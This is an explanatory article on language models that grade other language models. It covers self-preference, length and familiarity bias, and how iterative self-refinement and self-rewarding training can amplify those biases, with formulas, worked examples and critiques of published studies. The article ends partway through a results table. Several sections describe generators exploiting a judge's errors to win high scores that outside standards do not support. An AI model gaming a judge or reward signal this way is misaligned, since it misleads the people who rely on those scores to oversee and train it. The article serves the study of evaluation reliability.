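# Do language models that grade language models entrench their own style? Self-preference, length and fluency bias over repeated rounds

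## How language models grade text, and how grading becomes a loop

A language model can both write text and grade it. When given a question, an answer and an instruction to assess the answer, it returns a verdict, in words or as a number, that a program can read. A model in this role is a *judge*, and the model that wrote the answer is the *generator*. Developers use judges' verdicts to rank competing models, choose between drafts of the same text and train new models.

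People use language models to grade text mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended requests, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Such requests have no reference answer, and no simple program can grade the responses. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in place of human raters. Its choices matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans matched each other. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that once a model nears human level in a field, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it.

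### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads one question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, two models had to explain how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life and give three examples. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained on conversations, produced three near-identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B that was, wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer as more helpful, relevant and detailed. Few people would disagree, but the better answer was also much longer, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge is favoring quality or length.

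Alternatively, the judge gives a *score* to a single answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that awards up to 5 points one at a time, with one for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on. The judge writes a brief justification and ends with a line such as "Score: 4". With this prompt, one model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time, but with a differently worded 5-point prompt, the same model did so only 26.6% of the time.

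The newest format is the *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a sentence in all lowercase and gets "Here is a sentence". The judge should mark the lowercase criterion as not met because the H is capitalized. When criteria carry weights, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, a formula that *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out as a training objective. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points and misses one worth 3 scores 0.7.

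Each format has its own weaknesses. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the positions of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, so evaluators now commonly ask in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. Single scores avoid the pairing but can shift when the judge model changes. Rubrics avoid both problems but can rank answers less accurately. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared formats on 30 legal tasks, using answers the researchers had constructed at three levels of quality. Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores (a mean rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150), and this held for both attorneys and model graders. A bias measured in one format may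 therefore be larger, smaller or absent in another.

### What counts as bias

Saying that a judge "favours" an answer means only that it gives the answer a higher score. Favour becomes *bias* when the scores depart systematically from a standard outside the judge, such as ratings from a panel of people, a known answer, or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code does what it should). *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines bias as the average of the model's score minus the true score, so a positive value means the model overrates its own work.

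A judge shows *self-preference* if it overrates its own answers more than it overrates those of other models. To measure this, Pombal and colleagues take criteria that an answer objectively fails and count how often the judge marks them as met. They then divide the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of these failures in its own answers and 20% in the others, the ratio is 1.5 and the judge shows self-preference. If both rates are 30%, the ratio is 1 and the judge is merely lenient. The same calculation for other models from the judge's developer, as when one size of Google's Gemma judges another, gives *family preference*.

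A strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best ones, which is not bias. In an early study, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did. They did not conclude that this was self-preference, because their data were limited and it was hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. Similarly, *length bias* means favouring the longer of two equally good answers. Longer answers are often better, so a preference for them is not always bias.

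Whether a judge counts as biased can depend on the standard chosen. If human raters like long answers, a judge with the same preference has no length bias when measured against their ratings, but may have a large one when measured against unit tests. A judge's instructions can also make style part of the standard. Yuan and colleagues' prompt gives its fourth point only to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so a judge that rewards assistant-like prose under that prompt is following its instructions.

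One suspected source of self-preference is familiarity, which *perplexity* expresses as a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

If the model gave each token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; at one twentieth, it is 20. Low perplexity means that the model predicts the text well. A model's own output usually has low perplexity, since the model generates it by choosing likely tokens. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the log-probability of an answer under the current model as that model's score for it. A judge that scores this way necessarily favors familiar text. It also favors short text, because log-probabilities add up over tokens,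 so of two answers with equal perplexity (above 1) the longer gets the lower total. This is the reverse of length bias, and a reason not to assume that real judges, which write out a verdict, are just measuring perplexity.

### Three loops

A biased verdict given once distorts one ranking, but in a loop it determines what text the judge sees next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) likewise distinguishes how biased a judge is from what happens once an optimiser is attached to it. The three kinds of loop that matter here differ in which parts can change.

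**Self-refinement** changes the text but not the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) prompts a model to write an answer, criticize it in specific terms, and rewrite it using that criticism. The model repeats the last two steps until it signals that nothing needs fixing or reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the paper's experiments. In one example, the first draft is code that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model criticizes the code as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which the next draft uses. Xu and colleagues added a rule that a revision replaces the previous draft only if the model scores it higher. The model then selects drafts as well as criticizing them, so it can keep a draft it overrates or discard one it underrates.

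The other loops change weights, so the verdict has to become a training signal. The plainest signal is a *reward*, a number for each answer, which reinforcement learning pushes the generator to raise, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. The number can come directly from a judge or from a reward model, a network that researchers fit to many pairwise choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains on pairs, each consisting of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt, and minimises

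$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the generator stays to the reference. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the effect is strongest when the generator currently has the two in the wrong order. The formula doesn't include the reason the chosen answer won, so if it won because it was longer, the update trains the generator to write longer answers.

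**Training against a fixed outside judge** changes only the generator. The generator writes several answers to a prompt, a frozen judge scores them, and a training update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated generator then writes new answers for the same judge. The judge's errors stay the same across rounds, so the generator has many chances to produce answers that the judge overrates.

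**Self-rewarding training** gives both jobs to one model and lets both change. Yuan and colleagues began with a model that they had trained on human-written examples, and then ran these steps:

1. The current model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times over, and the scores are averaged.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a DPO pair. If the scores tie, the pair drops out.
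4. DPO on all the pairs produces the next model, which takes over as both generator and judge.

They ran two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. None of those pairs was meant to teach judging, so any change in the judge was a side effect. Other systems train the judge on purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a network that both writes and grades answers to hard-to-verify tasks. According to the report, reinforcement learning improves the two skills together, with a small set of human annotations. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, covers a related method for machine translation, SSR-Zero, in which one model alternates between translating and judging.

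### Answer drift and judge drift

Repeated judging by a biased judge could make two different things worse, but the bias alone doesn't show that either will get worse. Testing for each requires different observations.

*Answer drift* is the movement of answers, over rounds, towards what the judge scores highly, whether or not the judge changes. Researchers can track it by saving the answers from every round and applying a fixed measure, such as average length or the scores from a copy of the judge frozen at the start. A rise in these measures shows answer drift, but it does not show that the answers have become worse, since better answers can also score higher.

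*Judge drift* means that the judge's scores move further from an outside standard over successive rounds. Detecting it requires comparing the scores with that standard at every round. Xu and colleagues give a small example from a Yoruba translation about mice that used to be diabetic. On a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect), a human and GPT-4 both gave GPT-4's first attempt −11. After two rounds of self-refinement, the human score was again −11, but GPT-4's score had risen to 0. The translation still contained the mistake "non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", and only the wording around it had changed.

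GPT-4's weights had not changed, so judge drift in this sense can occur when the judge stays the same but the answers shift toward ones on which it makes larger errors. To find out whether the judge itself has changed, researchers need to have it score the same frozen set of answers each round and compare its scores with outside marks. A judge with fixed weights will give the same scores each time, apart from random variation, so falling agreement with the outside marks would show that the judge has changed.

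Published checks tend to cover part of this. Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on a fixed set of human-written answers. Its agreement with human rankings rose slightly while the model's own answers more than doubled in length, which suggests that the answers drifted but the judge did not. However, this set could not reveal errors that the judge makes only on the model's new, longer answers. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of software agents that judge their own work during training, compared the agent's verdicts with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5, on 200 sampled pairs every ten steps. Agreement fell somewhat late in training. The judge may have become worse, or the pairs may have become harder to tell apart if they came from the agent's latest work. Kimi K2.5 is also a language model, so the comparison would miss any error that both models make.

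### The effect to beat

Optimising against an imperfect judge goes wrong even without self-preference. The usual name for this is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting one large "gold" reward model play the part of human raters, training smaller proxy models on its choices, and then optimising a generator against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many samples by proxy score, the gold score followed

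$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the statistical distance (the KL divergence) between the optimised generator and the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, this $\beta$ having nothing to do with the one in DPO. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it has gone.

More data postpones the decline, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten therefore justifies only a fixed increase in $K$. The pattern also appears when language models act as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*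 (2026), generators received very high rewards from the small judges used to train them, but their scores from a stronger judge eventually fell.

None of this requires the judge to resemble the generator, because the generator can exploit any error it finds in the judge's scoring. These scaling experiments also don't show how much resemblance matters, because neither study compared a related judge with an unrelated one. Gao and colleagues built both proxies and generators from GPT-3 models, and Aouad and colleagues took both from the Qwen3 family.

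Self-preference may be worse when the judge resembles the generator. If a judge overrates what the generator already tends to write, a smaller change in the generator's writing is enough to trigger the judge's errors. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up this kind of failure in training, though they tested judges, not training runs. A judge from another developer may be less independent than it seems, because models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, according to research cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026). In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), wrong answers from models trained on their own verdicts also fooled a judge from another family.

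A judge that resembles the generator may add to the ordinary effect of optimising against an imperfect judge. To test this cleanly, researchers could train one generator twice with the same amount of optimisation, once against its own verdicts and once against those of an unrelated judge that was equally accurate at the start. They would then score both results against a standard independent of both judges.

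## Theory: when repeated selection strengthens a judge's preferences

Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often, and the two kinds are equally good. A judge compares random pairs and picks the long answer 60% of the time when a pair contains one of each. The next round's model is trained on the winners and reproduces their mix of long and short answers exactly.

Let $p$ be the share of long answers and $q$ the chance that the long one wins a mixed pair. Both answers are long with probability $p^2$, and then the winner is certainly long. The pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the winner is long with probability $q$. The next round's share is therefore

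$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q.$$

With $q$ fixed at 0.6, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% over three rounds and eventually approaches 100%. Rearranging gives $p'-p=(2q-1)\,p(1-p)$, so the same happens for any $q$ above one half, but more slowly when the bias is smaller. The formula doesn't include quality, so it would also describe a model improving if the judge picked long answers because they were better.

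In this version, the answers drift while the judge's preference stays at 60%. Suppose instead that the judge's preference $q$ rises with the share $p$ of answers in the favored style, so that $q = 0.6 + 0.4(p-0.5)$. That share then grows from 50% to 55%, 61% and 68% over three rounds.

| Share of long answers (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
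| Fixed judge | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 74 | 89 | 100 |
| Changing judge | 50 | 55 | 61 | 68 | 83 | 99 | 100 |
| Fixed judge, 10% outside text | 50 | 55 | 59 | 62 | 68 | 75 | 79 |
| Changing judge, 10% outside text | 50 | 55 | 59 | 64 | 74 | 88 | 91 |

After three rounds, the changing judge's $q$ has risen from 0.60 to 0.67, but the answers from the changing-judge and fixed-judge runs differ by only three percentage points. With 1,000 sampled answers from each run, the standard error of that difference is about two points. A short experiment that tracks only the answers, without a frozen test set for the judge, can therefore hardly distinguish a changing judge from a fixed one.

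A changing judge also creates a tipping point. Under the rule above, $q$ equals one half when long answers make up 25% of answers. Long answers take over if they start above that share and disappear if they start below it. With $q$ fixed at 0.6, they take over from any starting share above zero.

In the last two rows of the table, 10% of each round's data is fixed outside text, half of it long. This text keeps supplying short answers, so the fixed judge's loop settles near 79% long answers. It also removes the changing judge's tipping point, and that loop ends near 91% from any start. With only 2% outside text, the changing judge still has a tipping point near 20%, and a run that starts below it settles at about 6%.

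### The general form

Real answers differ in more than length, and training usually works with a reward and a penalty. The generator maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the exact solution for one round, in which the generator's new probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. If each round then takes the latest model as its reference, the factors multiply:

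$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_t$ is that probability after $t$ rounds. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score, computed by the same rule every round. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, so a small $\beta$ allows large moves. The sign $\propto$ means the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all answers to make the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called exponential tilting.

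If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.5 higher, then with $\beta=1$ the higher-scoring answer is 1.65 times as likely as the other after one round and 148 times as likely after ten. If every round instead used the *first* model as its reference, the ratio would stay at 1.65 however long training went on. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats this choice of reference as a setting that controls how far a model may move in total.

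According to the formula, $t$ rounds with penalty weight $\beta$ have the same optimum as one run with penalty weight $\beta/t$. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues derived the same equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and tested both versions on a summarisation task. No single value of $\beta$ matched the results of repeatedly resetting the reference. They think that resetting steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. The formula gives the result of perfect optimisation, and actual training can end up elsewhere.

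### Retraining on curated output

The same tilt can arise without reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from image generators such as Midjourney, which offer four pictures per request. Users enlarge the one they like, and enlarged pictures end up in datasets for later models. In the paper's theory, a model produces $K$ samples, a chooser picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model trains on the picks. With $K=2$ and two kinds of output, this gives the formula for $p'$ above. As $K$ grows, each round comes closer to reweighting each output's probability by exactly $e^{r}$, and in the limit $t$ rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning with $\beta=1/t$. A larger $K$ also speeds up the drift. If a judge picks the long answer in 60% of mixed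 pairs and $K$ is very large, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and then 77% over three rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, rises every round until only the highest-scoring outputs remain, in the proportions they had at the start. One of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier's confidence in its best guess as the reward. The reward did not explicitly favor any class, but the class proportions still became more unequal over the rounds because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, a judge whose instructions never mention length could still shift the length of outputs if its scores correlate with length.

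Mixing in real data kept the classes roughly even. The corresponding theorem limits how far the model can move from the reference data, but it applies only if curated samples number fewer than $1/(K-1)$ times the reference samples. Reference data must therefore make up more than half the total when the judge chooses between two samples, and more than three quarters when it chooses among four. The two-answer example settles at 79% with far less reference data, so this condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found, however, that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against people who chose samples maliciously.

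Later work relaxes the assumption of a single fixed preference. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds random differences between people and finds that the average of $e^r$ still rises. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two rewards that favour different outputs. If neither reward favours the outputs the other prefers, the output settles at a mixture that matches how often each reward is used. If the preferences overlap, the theory gives only a range for each side's share. With even alternation and an overlap factor of 0.2 (where 0 means none), that range is 37.5% to 62.5%. Alternating between two judges therefore protects variety only to the extent that their tastes differ.

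*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theory of a changing judge, although its judges are simulated users. Each round, the users' preference moves part of the way towards the model's average output. An output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the preference then takes over permanently. This generalizes the tipping point in the two-answer example. With enough reference data, the system has a single resting point, wherever it starts.

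The theorem requires a great deal of reference data. Its formula permits at most one sixth synthetic data even when users choose at random, and only about one part in ten billion at the choosiness set in the experiments. The experiments were nevertheless stable with 10% synthetic data. They are also a weak test of a changing preference, because the preference moved just 1% of the remaining distance per round, so more than four fifths of the initial preference remained after 20 rounds. The share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in that time, but a fixed preference for aeroplanes would have had much the same effect.

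Retraining the judge on outside labels may not solve the problem. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a reward model that developers refit each round to preference data on the generator's latest answers. The generator learns to produce the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates, and the next round's data then comes from those answers. In their small-scale tests, the errors were most likely to persist when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Their proofs assume that each generator has exactly one best-fitting reward model, an assumption that large neural networks don't satisfy. Self-rewarding training is more exposed to this problem than the loop they study, because it adds no outside labels.

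### When the reward is the model's own probability

In self-rewarding training, the reward changes whenever the generator does. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* makes this tractable by using a log-probability reward, $r_t=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) studied this kind of reward earlier, calling it "stylized" and a starting point for understanding more sophisticated self-judging.

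The theory assumes that every answer has the same number of tokens, $H$, which removes the usual advantage of short answers. The reward then equals $-H\log\mathrm{PPL}$, so it depends only on how familiar the text is, with more familiar text scoring higher.

Substituting this reward into the one-round solution gives

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_t\propto\pi_0^{\,(1+1/\beta)^t}.$$

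Suppose only two answers are possible, the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and $\beta=1$. The more likely answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. With the starting model's log-probabilities as a fixed reward, it would rise to 69%, 77% and 84%. The judge's preference grows from round to round by construction. The order of the answers never changes, so if the 40% answer was correct, it falls to 4%.

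The main theorem covers the more realistic case in which each round uses only $n$ sampled pairs. It limits how often, after $T$ rounds, the model gives its own top answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the proportion of such prompts is at most

$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad\text{where}\quad A=c^{-1/2}\quad\text{and}\quad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

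The term $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top answer, so it equals 10 if that probability is always 10%. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run gives to its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The proof requires $c$ and $\gamma$ to be positive, the ideal model to lie within the class that training can reach, and $\beta$ to be at most of order $1/\sqrt n$.

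The theorem is therefore about confidence, so a model that is 99% sure of a wrong answer counts as a success. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but it also describes them as self-correction that overcomes a poor start. In the bound, the effect of the starting model's uncertainty fades, but the effect of which answer it favoured does not. In the exact update above, that answer always wins.

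Even as a result about confidence, the theorem shows little benefit from repetition. Because $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$ and $B_T$ is never larger than $A$, so extra rounds can at most halve the stated bound. The bound is also very loose for long answers. If a model's top answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole answer has a probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$. With $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, and leaving out constants, the bound is then uninformative unless each round has more than five billion pairs, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained on a few thousand.

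He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested a wider family of rewards that a model can compute from its own behaviour, including its confidence and majority votes among its answers. Their theory also predicts that training sharpens the model's initial preferences. In the experiments, accuracy rose and then collapsed, at a point that depended mostly on the starting model. Sharpening helped where the model's confidence matched correctness. The study did not cover the self-rewarding that Yuan and colleagues used, in which the model writes a verdict. Neither theory establishes that written verdicts behave like log-probabilities.

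### Overrating without self-preference

Selection inflates scores even when the judge has no preference for any style. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge keeps the highest-scoring of $k$ answers. Scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. For $k=4$, the largest of four standard normal draws averages 1.03, so the winner's score averages 1.46. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so half of this is error, and the judge overrates the winner by 0.73 on average. For $k=32$, the largest draw averages 2.07 and the judge overrates the winner by 1.46 on average.

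*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the general expression $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\kappa_k$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality, and $\kappa_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ standard normal draws.

In this model, the winner is better than the average answer, by 0.73 with four answers and 1.46 with 32, and its quality keeps rising as $k$ grows. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires another cause, such as errors that are occasionally much larger than any real difference in quality. Even a neutral judge would produce a growing gap between its scores and an outside standard, so such a gap is weak evidence of self-preference.

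Hu and Tang treat errors common to all the candidates separately, because they shift every score by the same amount and don't affect which candidate wins. If a judge's self-preference is a flat bonus for everything it wrote, the bonus cancels in a loop where it wrote every candidate. Self-preference can affect selection in such a loop only if the bonus varies, with the model's most typical answers getting more than the rest. A flat bonus can still affect which answer wins when the model's answers compete with those of other models.

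A rule that keeps a revision only if it scores higher adds another bias. Suppose a revision makes a text worse by one unit and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. The rule accepts the revision 16% of the time, and in those cases the score rises by about half a unit on average. A draft accepted because of measurement error is also harder to replace, because later drafts have to beat its inflated score.

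Hu and Tang found this kind of overstatement in systems that rewrote their own instructions, and it shrank when they scored each version on more test items. Taking more measurements would do less to correct a judge's preferences. Averaging three scores from the same judge, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces random error but not the error the judge repeats every time.

### Where training departs from the theory

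The two-answer example predicts no average change when $q$ is one half, that is, when a model trains on its own output without selection. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism and trained each new model on its predecessor's text. The trait mostly held steady or faded. When the training text was model-written documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. The theory doesn't predict fading because it assumes perfect copying. In these runs, every round restarted from the original model, so any part of the trait that the new training failed to pick up was lost.

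The trait did grow reliably under DPO when Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected, and continued training from the latest weights. When they restarted from the original weights each round, the growth mostly disappeared. This fits the difference between a moving and a fixed reference in the tilting formula. However, the researchers imposed the preference themselves instead of having a judge score the answers, so the result shows that the effect of a consistent preference can accumulate, but not that language model judges have such a preference.

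Real training differs from the formulas in other ways that could make drift faster or slower. Tilting only reweights answers that the starting model could already produce, and it treats each prompt separately. Training a neural network on long answers to some prompts can lengthen its answers to others, and later rounds may contain answers longer than any in the first. DPO also uses the losing answers, and Yuan and colleagues paired the best of four answers with the worst, which is stronger selection than keeping the winner of a random pair. However, real judges respond to quality as well as style, which could slow drift. Most published runs are also short, which limits how far drift can go. In the example, two rounds raise the share of long answers from 50% to 60%, though it would eventually reach 100%.

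## Controlled tests of whether judges overrate their own answers

A loop amplifies whatever its judge consistently prefers, so it matters whether language models rate their own answers higher than those answers deserve. Counting how often a model picks its own answer over another model's is not enough to test this, because the count also rises with the quality of the model's answers. A model that writes the better answer 70% of the time should pick its own 70% of the time.

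In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared each judge's win rates with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. But the judges also gave some *other* models higher win rates than humans did, so the higher rates they gave themselves could reflect the same kind of disagreement with humans about quality. Later studies tried to hold quality fixed.

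### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can hold quality fixed by using questions that a program can mark. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). Each of eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. The judges made every comparison twice, once with each answer first.

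How often a judge picks its own answer is a misleading measure of bias, because the best judge did so most often. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55% of the mathematics comparisons, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 8%. But when exactly one of the two answers was correct, 97% of Qwen's votes for itself were right, compared with 52% of Llama's.

The harmful cases are those in which the judge's answer is wrong and the other model's is right. For each opponent $G$, the study takes those questions and computes the share on which judge $J$ still picks its own answer. It then averages over the seven opponents:

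$$H(J)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{G}\frac{\#\{J\text{ wrong},\ G\text{ right},\ J\text{ picks its own}\}}{\#\{J\text{ wrong},\ G\text{ right}\}}.$$

Qwen2.5-72B scored 86% on mathematics, 73% on knowledge and 63% on code. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30% on mathematics. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to favor their own answers more often, at least in mathematics and knowledge.

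The 86% average is less reliable than it looks because it weights all seven opponents equally. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but most of those five are weak models that rarely solve a problem Qwen misses, so each 100% probably comes from only a few questions. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the rates were 53% and 50%.

A more serious problem is that $H$ could be high even for a judge with no bias toward its own answers. A model that got a question wrong usually judges its wrong answer to be correct, and it may pick that answer over the right one no matter who wrote it.

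### Gold judgments from other models

Most requests to chat assistants have no checkable answer. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a majority vote of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the "gold judgment" in place of an answer key. Their DBG score is the win rate of a judge's answers when it grades them itself, minus their win rate under the gold judgment.

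The paper derives the score from a standard model of pairwise choice. Let $\delta$ be the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of its opponent's, and let $b$ be the bonus that the judge adds to its own answer. An unbiased judge picks the answer with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same squashing function as in DPO, and a biased one with probability $\sigma(\delta+b)$. The DBG score is the average difference over prompts:

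$$\mathrm{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big].$$

This correction can reverse a conclusion. On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended user instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen's win rate was 52.3% when it was the judge and 54.5% under the gold judgment. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have seemed to show mild self-preference, because its win rate was only 50.0% when Llama was the judge.

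The paper concludes that larger models have less self-preference. Many large models scored close to zero, while small ones could score very high. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a judge's DBG score also rises when it judges badly. A judge that picks at random gives itself a 50% win rate. If its answers should win only 8% of the time, it scores 42 points with no preference for itself. The formula also has a ceiling effect. If two models have the same bonus, $b=2$, but one writes answers that are better by $\delta=1.5$, the better model scores 15 points, because it was already winning 82% of the time and had little room to rise, while the worse model scores 44.

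The gold judgments are also too rough to measure small biases. On 100 prompts, they agreed with human annotators about the better answer 74% of the time. The overall win rates were closer, at 66% and 63%, but that 3-point gap is as large as many of the scores for big models.

### Pairs of equal quality

A fair judge has no reason to prefer its own answer to an equally good one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and two answers to the same prompt counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, judging each pair in both orders.

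The bias score is

$$\beta=\rho-\rho_0.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times. For the baseline, the judge compared equal answers from two other models, one of them designated in advance as the target. The baseline $\rho_0$ is the share of these pairs in which the judge picked the target's answer both times.

| Judge | Picked own answer in both orders ($\rho$) | Baseline ($\rho_0$) | Bias ($\beta$) |
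|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | +0.181 |
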